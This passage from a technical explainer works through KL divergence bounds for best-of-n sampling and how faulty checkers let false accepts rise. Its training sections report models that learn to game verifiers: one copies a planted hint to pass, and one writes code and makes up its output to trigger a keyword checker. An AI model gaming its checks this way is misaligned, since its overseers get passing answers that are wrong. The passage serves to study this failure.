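The derivation of the formula treats each output as a single point on the ranked line from 0 to 1, but an output with probability P takes up an interval of length P. The winning point is more likely to fall towards the right end of that interval, and the formula includes this tilt in the divergence. The tilt doesn't affect what the user gets, because the output is the same wherever in its interval the point falls.

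The proof by Beirami and colleagues also gives the exact size of the overcount. For each output, let K be the KL divergence between the winning point's position within the interval and a uniformly random position there. Then

formula − true KL divergence = average of K over returned outputs

Outputs with tied scores share one interval, because random tie-breaking does not depend on position within the interval. A million programs with the same score therefore count as one output with their combined probability.

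The formula doesn't overcount if every interval has zero length. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) gives an example where the output is a random number between 0 and 1 and larger numbers score higher. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit has finitely many outputs, so the formula is always at least slightly too high for n above 1.

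### How large the gap can be

If no two outputs tie and none has a probability above δ, the gap between the formula and the true value is at most

2n(n−1)δ

With ten draws and δ = 0.0001, this bound is 0.018 nats, so the formula's 1.40 is nearly exact. Beirami and colleagues also prove a sharper version, which replaces δ with the probability that two draws are identical. Since n draws contain n(n−1)/2 pairs, the gap in nats is at most four times the expected number of identical pairs. If different outputs can have equal scores, the bound uses the expected number of equal-score pairs instead.

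Both bounds on the gap between the formula and the true KL divergence can be very loose. With 10,000 equally likely outputs and 100 draws, they allow a gap of 1.98 nats, but the actual gap is about 0.000004. For equally likely outputs, the formula stays accurate until n approaches the number of outputs.

For large n, the true KL divergence depends on ε, the probability of the top-scoring output. (If several outputs tie for the top score, ε is their combined probability.) Once n is far above 1/ε, best-of-n almost always returns this output. Its probability rises from ε to nearly 1, so the KL divergence levels off at log(1/ε). The formula's value keeps growing with n and exceeds the true KL divergence by about log(nε) − 1. For the coin with a thousand draws, this approximation gives a gap of 5.21 nats, and the actual gap is 5.22.

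The divergence cannot exceed log(1/ε) at smaller n either. Selection can multiply the top output's probability by at most 1/ε, since no probability exceeds 1. It multiplies the probability of any lower-scoring output by at most n(1−ε)^(n−1). This is also no more than 1/ε, because nε(1−ε)^(n−1) is the chance that exactly one of the n draws is top-scoring. A tester can therefore use the smaller of the formula and log(1/ε) as an upper bound. If a judge model gives its highest mark to 5% of outputs, the KL divergence is at most log 20, or 3.0 nats, for any number of draws.

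### A rare top-scoring output

Beirami and colleagues derive a tighter upper bound by treating the top output exactly and everything below it as a continuum of points:

d_n(ε) = (1−ε)^n · [log n + (n−1) log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + (1 − (1−ε)^n) · log[(1 − (1−ε)^n)/ε]

The second term is the top output's exact contribution, and the first is an upper limit on the contribution of the other outputs. When ε is close to zero, the bound is nearly equal to the formula.

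A tester often won't know ε, because the top-scoring output may never have turned up, so Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that doesn't need it. The tester runs best-of-n, looks up the base model's probability for the returned output, substitutes it for ε in d_n, and averages the result over many runs.

One of their test cases has five outputs. The top-scoring one has probability 0.0001, and the other four share the rest equally. The next table gives the values in nats.

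| Draws, n | Chance of drawing the top output | True KL divergence | Estimator, on average | Bound d_n(ε) | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.41 | 1.41 | 3.62 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.82 | 1.82 | 5.91 | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 5.67 | 5.68 | 8.18 | 8.21 |
| 100,000 | practically 100% | 9.21 | 9.21 | 9.21 | 10.51 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 9.21 | 9.21 | 9.21 | 12.82 |

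With 100 draws, best-of-n almost always returns the second-best output, which has a probability of about 1/4, so the KL divergence is close to log 4, or 1.39 nats. It changes little until the draws have a fair chance of including the top output, then climbs steeply to log 10,000, or 9.21 nats. At 10,000 draws, the KL divergence is 5.67 nats, of which the top output contributes 5.53.

If the top output is a false accept, this climb occurs when selection starts to find it, at n around 1/p, as the waiting-time arithmetic predicts. Nothing in the flat stretch indicates that the climb is coming. The formula misses both the flat stretch and the climb because it rises by about 2.3 nats with every tenfold increase in n.

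With several rare outputs, the divergence can rise in steps as n grows. In another test case, the three top-scoring outputs have probabilities of 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1, from highest score to lowest. The divergence levels off near 2.3 nats, then rises to about 6.9 once n passes 1,000 and to 11.5 once n passes 100,000.

The estimator is close to the true value on average, but single runs vary a lot. In the five-output case with 1,000 draws, a run gives 5.91 nats if it finds the top output and 1.39 if it doesn't. About 14% of the time, twenty such runs would all miss the top output, and the tester would report 1.39 nats instead of 1.82.

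### Is the estimator an upper bound on average?

Beirami and colleagues conjectured that the estimator's average is never below the true KL divergence. They had no proof, although the conjecture held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests. It follows from their own expression for the gap:

1. When best-of-n returns an output with probability P, the estimator equals the formula minus (1 − (1−P)^n) times K*. Here K* is the overcount K for an interval of length P at the very top of the line.
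2. Moving an interval of fixed length to the right lowers K, because the winner's density n·u^(n−1) then changes by a smaller factor from one end to the other. (The derivative of K with respect to position is the covariance of an increasing and a decreasing function, which cannot be positive.) K* is therefore no larger than the output's actual K.
3. The estimator thus subtracts at most K for each returned output. Subtracting exactly K would give the true KL divergence on average, so the estimator's average is at least that large.

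Ties lengthen an interval, which raises K, so the conjecture also holds for tied scores, though it may be of little use there. Suppose a test suite accepts 20% of a model's programs and the exact text of each program is extremely improbable. With 1,000 draws, the estimator gives about 5.91 nats, the same as the formula, but the true value is 1.61.

Without ties, the formula's accuracy depends on how predictable the outputs are. Beirami and colleagues compared the formula with their own estimator on four prompts, using Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They scored each response by its probability under the base model. For prompts with a predictable answer, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was too high even at about 20 draws, while their estimator stayed close to the tighter bound. This scoring tends to widen the gap between the formula and the true KL divergence,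 because the most probable response gets the top score. But the results were similar when shorter responses scored higher.

### The exact value for a pass/fail checker

*BOND* (2024), on training a model to imitate best-of-n, derives the exact probability of each returned output when scores tie. For a pass/fail checker, this reduces to the factors given earlier: best-of-n multiplies the probability of every accepted output by (1 − (1−a)^n)/a, and that of every rejected output by (1−a)^(n−1). Write A for the chance that best-of-n returns an accepted output, which is 1 − (1−a)^n. Averaging the logarithms of the two factors over returned outputs gives

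KL = A log(A/a) + (1−A) log[(1−A)/(1−a)]

This is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities A and a. If the checker accepts 20% of draws and n = 10, then A is 0.893 and the divergence is 1.12 nats, compared with the formula's 1.40. As n grows, A approaches 1 and the divergence approaches log(1/a), which here is log 5, or 1.61 nats.

The table also includes the hard prompt from earlier, where the checker accepts only 0.11% of draws.

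| Draws, n | True KL, a = 0.2 | True KL, a = 0.0011 | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.12 | 0.015 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 1.61 | 0.38 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 1.61 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| 10,000 | 1.61 | 6.81 | 8.21 |
| Limit | 1.61 | 6.81 | none |

On the hard prompt with ten draws, the formula gives about 90 times the true KL divergence. The checker rejects all ten draws 98.9% of the time, and best-of-n then returns a random rejected output, which is almost the same as drawing once from the base model. So the formula can be far too high at small n as well as at large n, if most outputs tie for the lowest score.

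Best-of-n that breaks ties at random raises the chance of acceptance from a to A with the smallest possible KL divergence, because it leaves the proportions among the accepted outputs unchanged, and likewise among the rejected ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), on training models for mathematical reasoning, derives this minimum from the data processing inequality, which implies that the KL divergence cannot increase when each distribution is reduced to its chance of acceptance. The paper assumes a perfect verifier, but the argument works for any pass/fail checker.

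Ranking the accepted outputs by a second score, such as speed, removes the ties among them. If each accepted output is improbable and the rejected ones still tie, the KL divergence becomes the formula's value multiplied by A. At a = 0.2, the divergence rises from 1.12 to 1.25 nats for ten draws, but from 1.61 to 5.91 nats for a thousand. The same change raised the rate of returned false accepts from 0.5% to 63% in the running example, when false accepts ranked highest.

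### Resampling until acceptance, and selection in blocks

As shown earlier, resampling until acceptance has a KL divergence of log(1/a), the limit in the last row of the table. Best-of-n with the same pass/fail checker stays below this value because it sometimes returns a rejected output.

A tester who doesn't know a can estimate log(1/a) from the number of rejections alone. Beirami and colleagues prove that if the first acceptance comes on draw M, the sum

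1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M−1)

equals the KL divergence on average. An acceptance on the first draw counts as 0, and one on the fifth draw as 2.08. The proof is short. The term 1/j appears in the sum whenever the first j draws all fail, which has probability (1−a)^j, and adding up (1−a)^j/j over all j gives log(1/a). Unlike the estimator for best-of-n, this one needs no output probabilities.

When the checker gives graded scores, no outputs tie and each output is improbable, resampling until a draw reaches a threshold that 2.7% of draws meet has the same KL divergence as best-of-100. It takes about 37 draws on average instead of 100, but its output outscores a fresh draw from the base model slightly less often, 98.7% of the time compared with 99.0%. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n gets a better score for a given KL divergence, while resampling gets a better score for a given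 amount of computing.

The formula's upper bound for best-of-n applies when the program selects among complete outputs. Some systems instead draw n continuations of the next block of text, keep the best one and repeat. Beirami and colleagues show that the KL divergence is then at most the formula's value times the average number of blocks. For ten blocks with the best of four each time, the limit is 6.4 nats. Treating the 40 draws as complete outputs and using n = 40 in the formula would give 2.71 nats, which could be too low.

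### Softened best-of-n

Soft best-of-n also draws n outputs but picks one of them at random, with probability proportional to e^(βr), where r is the output's score and β sets how strongly the rule favours high scores. At β = 0 the rule returns a random draw, and for very large β it becomes ordinary best-of-n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that for a fixed β, the distribution of the chosen output approaches a "tilted" distribution as n grows, and the divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the tilted distribution, each output's probability is its base probability multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that the total is 1.

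Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the rule's KL divergence from the base model. For scores between 0 and R, it is at most

log[n / (1 + (n−1)e^(−βR))]

The bound is exact at β = 0, where it equals zero. As β goes to infinity, it approaches log n, which exceeds the formula for ordinary best-of-n by (n−1)/n.

*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves that, for any n, soft best-of-n has no larger a KL divergence from the base model than its tilted target has. It also gives an upper bound that a tester can estimate by sampling. For each pool of n draws, the tester calculates the selection probabilities w₁ to wₙ and adds up wᵢ log(n·wᵢ). The average of this sum over many pools is at least the true KL divergence, and this average exceeds the target's divergence by less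 than log 2. A numerical search suggested that the largest possible excess is closer to 0.15 nats. In the paper's tests, 16 pools were enough for a reliable upper bound.

If a pass/fail checker accepts 20% of draws, and each accepted output in a pool of ten is ten times as likely to win as each rejected one, the true KL divergence is 0.43 nats, compared with 1.12 for ordinary best-of-ten. The sampled bound averages 0.51 nats, the tilted target's divergence is 0.62, and the bound by Aminian and colleagues is 1.66.

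The bound is loose here because it depends only on n, β and the range of the scores. Phan and colleagues tested this on a model with eight possible outputs by changing which outputs got the high scores. The true divergence was small when common outputs got them and much larger when rare ones did, but the bound stayed the same.

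## Does a small KL divergence mean that false accepts stay rare?

It does only if the KL divergence is tiny or the false accepts start out astronomically improbable. Call any way of producing outputs, by selection or by a trained model, a policy. If false accepts have probability p under the base model and a higher probability q under the policy, then

KL ≥ q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

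*Mining or Synthesis?* uses the data processing inequality to derive this minimum for correct answers. The minimum also holds for false accepts or any other set of outputs.

Raising false accepts from p = 0.001 to q = 0.5 therefore takes at least 2.76 nats. Best-of-n gets there with 693 draws if false accepts score highest, and at n = 693 the formula gives 5.54 nats, about twice the minimum. An identity in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) shows where the rest goes:

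KL = minimum + q × (KL among false accepts) + (1 − q) × (KL among all other outputs)

The last two terms measure how much the policy changes the proportions within each group. If no outputs tie, the KL divergence of best-of-693 consists of 2.76 nats from the minimum, 0.01 from the false accepts and 2.77 from the other outputs. The term for the other outputs is large because half of the pools contain no false accept, and best-of-693 then returns the highest-scoring of 693 other outputs.

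### The same 3 nats, used in two ways

*Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (2026) uses the inequality in reverse, fixing the divergence and solving for the largest probability an event can reach. With 3 nats, an event with an initial probability of one in a million can reach about 26%.

Best-of-n has a divergence of 3 nats at about n = 54. It multiplies the probability of any event by at most n, so it can raise the same region's probability to at most 0.0054%, nearly 5,000 times less. The table repeats the comparison for other values of n, assuming that false accepts score highest and no outputs tie.

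| Draws, n | KL (nats) | Best-of-n, p = 10^-6 | Most that this KL allows, p = 10^-6 | Best-of-n, p = 0.001 | Most that this KL allows, p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.0002% | 2.1% | 0.2% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.001% | 13% | 1.0% | 29% |
| 54 | 3.01 | 0.0054% | 26% | 5.3% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.1% | 48% | 63% | 90% |

The gap is so wide because KL divergence averages logarithms of probability ratios. The policy that reaches 26% makes the region about 260,000 times as likely, but the logarithm of 260,000 is only 12.5. Outputs in the region make up 26% of what the policy returns, so they contribute 3.2 nats. The other outputs become slightly less likely, which subtracts 0.2. A KL limit therefore allows an arbitrarily large ratio for a single event if the policy returns that event rarely enough.

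Best-of-54 has a KL divergence of 3 nats, but raising the probability of the one-in-a-million region to 0.0054% requires a minimum of only 0.00016 nats. Nearly all the rest comes from a general preference for high-scoring outputs.

For a quick upper limit on q, a tester can use

q ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/p)

which gives 26.7% in the 3-nat example. Since p enters only through its logarithm, making false accepts much rarer helps surprisingly little. At one in a billion, 3 nats can still raise them to 17%. For 3 nats to guarantee a rate below 1%, p would have to be under about 10^-133.

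A guarantee for more ordinary values of p needs a very tight KL limit. To keep a false accept below 1%, the limit has to be 0.014 nats when p is 0.001 and 0.082 nats when p is one in a million. Both are well below the 0.19 nats of best-of-2. A tester who can limit the largest probability ratio instead gets a much better guarantee, because a ratio of at most 54 keeps every one-in-a-million event at or below 0.0054%.

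### What an average over prompts can hide

Reported KL figures are usually averages over many prompts. An average of 0.03 nats could mean 3 nats on 1% of the prompts and none on the others. On that 1%, the probability of a false accept could rise from one in a million to 26%.

The overall rate would then be 0.26%. If the policy instead used 0.03 nats on every prompt, it could raise the rate to 0.41% on each. So the average divergence limits the average rate of false accepts, even when the policy concentrates the shift on a few prompts. But a user who keeps sending one of the affected prompts would get a false accept about a quarter of the time. Best-of-n can't concentrate its effect like this, because the factor of n applies on every prompt.

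A per-token average is also easy to misread, because the divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 3 nats for an answer of 300 tokens.

### "Not all nats are equal"

Hilton and Gao made this remark in their post for OpenAI, after finding that best-of-n uses a small KL divergence more efficiently than reinforcement learning does.

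This is consistent with the table, where best-of-n raises the probability of a false accept far less per nat, because Hilton and Gao considered objectives averaged over all outputs. Favouring high scores across the whole ranking is an efficient way to raise an average score, but a very inefficient way to raise the probability of one rare region. A trained model's 3 nats might also come from changes in tone or length that don't affect false accepts. Two methods at the same KL divergence can therefore carry very different risks, and a tester who has measured false accepts under one can't assume the same rate for the other.

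### When almost no KL divergence is enough

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more extreme result for rewards with no upper limit. It assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, and that rewards for the base model's outputs have a finite mean and a heavy tail. A heavy tail means that the chance of a reward above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(sx) times this chance goes to infinity for every s > 0.

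Under these premises, for any chosen reward and any positive KL divergence, some policy has a higher average reward and a lower KL divergence, averaged over positions in the text. If the true usefulness of the outputs has a light tail, such a policy is in the limit no more useful than the base model, and its high reward comes from errors in the reward.

The proof raises the chance of a reward above a high threshold t to c/t, for a constant c. This adds about c or more to the average reward. The divergence is roughly (c/t) log(1/P), where P is the original chance of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

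Suppose P = t^(−3) and c = 10. At t = 10,000, raising the chance of exceeding the threshold from 10^(−12) to c/t = 0.001 takes only 0.02 nats. At t = 1,000,000, raising it to c/t takes 0.0003 nats. If P were e^(−t) instead, raising it to c/t would take about 10 nats at either threshold.

The theorem doesn't cover pass/fail rewards, because they never exceed 1 and so have no heavy tail. A policy can't offset the rarity of an event with an enormous reward. At a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, it can raise the acceptance rate by at most 10 percentage points. Kwa and colleagues suggest bounded rewards as a way to prevent the problem. But the inequality for rare regions doesn't depend on rewards, so it still holds when they are bounded, and 3 nats can still raise the probability of a false accept from one in a million to 26%.

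A model with a length limit has finitely many outputs, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as heavy-tailed in practice if it can take large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well. The two public reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed.

They also searched for token sequences that one of these models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score highly. The best sequence had a probability of about 10^-582 under the base model, Llama 2 7B-chat. Returning it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, more than best-of-n with a million draws, and would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A small KL divergence does protect against this error, because gibberish found by a search can be improbable enough, but it doesn't protect against a false accept that turns up once in a million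 ordinary samples.

### Training against a faulty checker

The inequality shows what a policy could do with a given divergence, but training may not find such a policy. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the model Qwen2-0.5B had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, and the checker checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint produced a false accept.

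After initial fine-tuning, the model gave correct answers 30.5% of the time and false accepts 39.1% of the time. The researchers then trained it for 20 rounds without a KL penalty, using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. The acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correct answers fell to 2.2% and false accepts rose to 97.2%.

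By the inequality, the increase in false accepts required a KL divergence of at least 0.80 nats, about what the formula gives for best-of-five. The actual divergence may have been much larger, since the model could also have changed in other ways. Still, a KL limit of 1 nat would not by itself have ruled out this outcome.

If every prompt had the same proportions of correct answers and false accepts, resampling the starting model until the checker accepted an output would have returned a false accept 56% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.36 nats. Unlike resampling, GRPO changed the proportions of correct answers and false accepts among accepted outputs, although the checker gave both the same reward.

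*Verifier Errors in RLVR* also analyses training with a KL penalty, which subtracts β times the average divergence from the reward. The penalty limits how far the model moves from the base model, but not whether it moves toward false accepts. In an idealised version of training that starts at the base model, the divergence never exceeds (1 − a)/β, where a is the starting acceptance rate. With β = 1 and a = 0.695, the limit is 0.31 nats, which still allows false accepts to rise from 39% to about 77%. With β = 0.1, the limit is 3.05 nats, which allows them to rise to almost 100%.

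Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) explain in *Wrong the Same Way* that, at the exact optimum of a pass/fail reward with a KL penalty, the false share on each prompt is the same as in the base model. They trained a small model on single-digit multiplication to see how real training departs from this. The false share, averaged over prompts, was about 13% before training. GRPO lowered it by 10 percentage points when the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one prompt, but raised it by 66 points when the checker accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 prompts.

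The prompts share the model's parameters, so rewarding a wrong answer on one prompt can make it more likely on others, while training on prompts where the checker rejects it makes it less likely. In one-prompt runs with another optimizer, a strong KL penalty kept the false share close to the base model's, when training would otherwise have lowered it. The penalty also cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

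Reinforcement learning also has to sample a false accept before it can reward one. Each GRPO run in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* drew 320 answers. If one in a million answers had been a false accept at the start, a run would have had only a 0.03% chance of drawing any. The 26% figure is the highest false-accept rate possible at a KL divergence of 3 nats, and a short training run would be unlikely to come near it unless rewards for similar outputs made false accepts more likely.

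A longer training run samples more answers, so it has more chances to include a false accept. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. They drew 256 answers at every training step, so a false accept with probability p = 0.001 per answer would appear in about 23% of steps. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and make up the code's output. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that this model ended with 0.6% of answers correct, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate checker.

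Egashira and colleagues found that such a collapse can happen even when the checker's false positive rate is very low at the start. The starting frequency still matters. Gupta and Joshi report that the accuracy loss in these experiments tracked how often the model used the trigger at first, multiplied by how much more reward the trigger earned than other answers. When the checker accepted a trigger only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

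## Do more samples raise or lower accuracy when the checker makes mistakes?

In 2024, Brown and colleagues had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct attempt each issue in SWE-bench Lite 250 times. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. An issue counted as solved if any attempt passed its tests, so the 56% includes any false accepts.

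The same work found that extra samples helped little when a majority vote or a reward model had to pick the answer. On MATH problems, the chance that a pool from Llama-3-8B-Instruct contained a correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of the selected answer rose by at most 0.91 percentage points, from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Later work explains why accuracy can level off like this, and why it sometimes falls.

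### Reading accuracy off the ROC curve

Suppose a graded checker accepts every answer to one prompt that scores above some threshold. Let T be the share of correct answers it accepts, and F the share of wrong answers it accepts (the false positive rate). Lowering the threshold from the top score to the bottom raises both from 0 to 1. Plotting T against F gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

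A checker that scores at random produces the diagonal line T = F. A perfect checker's curve rises straight to T = 1 while F is still zero. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one.

Dorner and colleagues prove that the accuracy of best-of-n on a prompt depends only on this curve and on c, the chance that a single draw is correct. To see why, count the ways a wrong answer can win:

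1. A given draw is wrong with probability 1 − c. If it is, its position among the wrong answers, measured by F, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
2. It wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower. Each does so with probability ψ(F) = (1 − c)(1 − F) + c(1 − T(F)).
3. Any of the n draws could be the winner, so the chances add up.

The accuracy is therefore

1 − n(1 − c) ∫ ψ(F)^(n−1) dF, with F running from 0 to 1.

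For a perfect checker, this reduces to 1 − (1 − c)^n, the chance that at least one of the n samples is correct. For two samples, it gives c + c(1 − c)(2 × area − 1), so a second sample raises accuracy exactly when the area under the curve is above one half.

As n grows, the integral depends more and more on the part of the curve near the origin, where only the highest scores count. If the curve leaves the origin with slope m, accuracy approaches

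cm / (cm + 1 − c)

As the number of samples grows, the odds that the selected answer is correct approach m times their original value. With c = 0.2, accuracy approaches 71% for a slope of m = 10 and 96% for m = 100. The limit is 100% if some correct answers outscore every wrong one, and zero if the curve starts out flat.

The same formula applies to a pass/fail checker. With random tie-breaking, its curve consists of two straight lines, the first with slope T/F. If every rejected answer in the running example is wrong, the checker accepts all correct answers and 0.125% of wrong ones. The slope is then 1/0.00125 = 800, and the limit is one minus the false share, or 99.5%.

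Accuracy can fall as n grows only if the curve is not concave, meaning its slope increases somewhere as F grows. On a concave curve, a higher score never makes an answer less likely to be correct, and Dorner and colleagues prove that extra draws then never lower accuracy. They also prove that, on a concave curve, resampling until acceptance is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of draws. Any advantage disappears at large n, where the two methods converge.

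### Why small n cannot predict large n

Results at small n do not determine those at large n. To prove this, take any checker whose accuracy approaches a limit below 100%, and move a fraction δ of the wrong answers above every correct answer. Each draw is one of these answers with probability p = (1 − c)δ, so n draws include at least one with probability at most np. Accuracy at n therefore changes by at most np, which can be made as small as we like for any fixed n by choosing a small enough δ. But the curve now starts flat, because the highest-ranked answers are all wrong, so accuracy tends to zero as n grows.

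Moving some correct answers to the top instead makes the limit 100%, again with almost no effect at small n. Assuming a concave curve rules out the collapse to zero but still gives no useful upper bound on accuracy.

In the running example, suppose again that every rejected answer is wrong, so c = 0.2, and that the false accepts, which have probability p = 0.001, outscore every correct answer. Best-of-n is then right if the pool contains a correct answer and no false accept, which has probability 0.999^n − 0.799^n. The next table compares best-of-n's accuracy under this checker with its accuracy under a perfect one.

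| Draws, n | Perfect checker | False accepts on top, p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| 24 | 99.5% | 97.2% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 36.8% |
| 5,000 | practically 100% | 0.7% |

At ten draws the two differ by less than a percentage point. Accuracy with the flawed checker peaks at 24 draws, is still above 90% at 100, and collapses as n passes 1/p. The area under the checker's ROC curve is 0.99875, so it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one almost every time. This high area doesn't prevent the collapse at large n, because the false accepts occupy only the first 0.125% of the curve's horizontal axis.

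### Tests on GSM8K and MATH500

Dorner and colleagues tested the formulas on individual GSM8K questions. They drew 1,000 answers per question from small Qwen3 and Llama models, and had other models reason about each answer and score it from 0 to 10. On one question, several checkers gave nearly the same best-of-n accuracy up to three draws and then diverged, as expected from their ROC curves. In a harder comparison, where Llama-3.2-3B wrote the answers, the predictions were off by less than one percentage point.

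The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ROC curve and the best-of-n simulation both came from the same 1,000 answers. Any false accept too rare to appear among those answers was missing from both the prediction and the result. The test mainly confirms that the formula and its treatment of tied scores work with real scores.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so the researchers also ran both selection rules on the full GSM8K and MATH500 test sets. Qwen3-1.7B wrote the answers, and either Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-32B was the checker that scored them. Resampling, with a limit of 25 draws, was more accurate than best-of-n at the same average number of samples, but the difference disappeared as that number grew. On GSM8K, the two checkers gave the same accuracy with few samples but noticeably different accuracy with more.

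### Four patterns from two tails

The ROC curve describes what happens to accuracy but not why wrong answers should get the top scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) offers an explanation based on how the scores are distributed. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer in the pool outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Typical scores mostly decide which is higher in small pools, while in large pools it depends on whether the scores of correct or wrong answers extend further into the upper tail.

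Accuracy can rise or fall from one draw to two, and it can end up higher or lower in the limit of large n, which gives four patterns. The last column shows when each occurs if both groups have normally distributed scores. "Spread" means the standard deviation.

| From one draw to two | Limit as n grows | Typical pattern | Scores of correct answers, compared with wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 100% | Keeps rising | Higher mean, equal or larger spread |
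| Falls | 100% | Falls, then rises | Lower mean, larger spread |
| Rises | 0% | Rises, then falls | Higher mean, smaller spread |
| Falls | 0% | Keeps falling | Lower mean, equal or smaller spread |

The third pattern occurs when a checker scores correct answers higher on average but its scores for wrong answers vary widely. Its ROC curve has slope zero at the origin because wrong answers increasingly outnumber correct ones at the highest scores. Even in the first pattern, the error shrinks only as a power of n, while with a perfect checker it shrinks exponentially.

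For the third pattern, Yano and colleagues estimate where the wrong answers catch up. The highest of n normal scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) times the spread. Setting this equal for the two groups and solving for n gives

n* = exp[(gap in means)² / (2 × (gap in spreads)²)]

If the means differ by 1 and the spreads by 0.25, the exponent is 1/(2 × 0.0625) = 8, so n* is about 3,000. Because of the exponential, n* is very sensitive to the spreads. It would be about 260 draws if they differed by 0.3, and about 270,000 if they differed by 0.2.

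The formula is a first approximation, and Yano and colleagues caution that n* is a crossover scale, not the exact best n. The two can differ greatly. Suppose that half of all draws are correct, with scores that have mean 1 and spread 1, and that the wrong draws' scores have mean 0 and spread 1.25. Calculated numerically, accuracy peaks at about 74% near 30 draws, falls to 63% at 3,000, and returns to 50% only at around 50,000. Yano and colleagues found that n* agreed well with the best n in simulations with normal scores, but this example shows that it does not always do so.

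Accuracy also falls more gradually in the normal model than in the running example, where a separate group of false accepts makes it collapse once n passes 1/p. The normal model has two overlapping bell curves and no such group, so the decline is spread over several powers of ten in n.

### Real reward scores and a stopping rule

For a test on real scores, Yano and colleagues reused the responses that Brown and colleagues had released, 10,000 for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming. Six reward models scored the responses. To simulate best-of-n, the researchers drew n responses from the 10,000 and repeated this 1,000 times for each n.

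Accuracy often rose more slowly than the chance that the pool contained a correct answer, and in some settings it levelled off or fell. Correct responses had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong responses often varied more, a combination that makes accuracy rise and then fall. One reward model was largely an exception.

These measurements support the explanation, but they describe the bulk of the scores better than the extreme tail. When n is in the thousands, a simulation that draws from 10,000 stored responses keeps selecting the same few top-scoring ones, so those few determine whether accuracy on a problem ends near zero or near 100%.

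The researchers turned their formula into a stopping rule that needs no labels. After at least 32 samples, a program fits two bell curves to the scores and treats the group with the higher mean as correct. It stops sampling and returns the best answer so far if the lower group has the larger spread and the estimated n* is no larger than the number of samples drawn.

They reported the most detailed results for RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, a reward model with which accuracy fell especially often. On datasets where more samples reduced accuracy, the rule was more accurate than ordinary best-of-n and used far fewer samples. Where accuracy kept rising, the rule did not improve it, as expected, because the rule can only stop sampling early.

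The rule offers little protection against a rare group of false accepts. In the running example, 32 draws contain no false accept 97% of the time, so the scores don't show that accuracy will fall with more samples. If a false accept did appear, its high score would put it in the group that the program treats as correct.

### Code that passes the tests

With pass/fail checkers, the share of returned answers that are wrong rises with n. Stroebl and colleagues measured this on short Python tasks, using the original unit tests as the checker and the extended tests as the ground truth. For each model, they drew at least 200 samples per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. They drew 1,000 per HumanEval task for Command Light, a weak model, because it produced no passing program for so many tasks.

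They compared each model's accuracy on a single sample with its accuracy if it could resample without limit until a program passed. For each task, the accuracy with resampling is one minus the share of passing programs that are wrong, and they averaged this over tasks. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often, and the relationship was close to linear across several model families.

This limits the accuracy that resampling can reach. If a weak model's programs that pass the tests are correct less often than a strong model's first attempts, no number of samples lets the weak model match the strong one. This was true of several of the models when compared with GPT-4o.

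The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider on these tasks. When a model had no passing programs for a task, the share of its passing programs that were wrong was unknown, so Stroebl and colleagues calculated upper and lower bounds by counting such tasks as all correct or all wrong. Command Light had no passing programs for a substantial fraction of tasks.

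### Why the false share rises with the number of attempts

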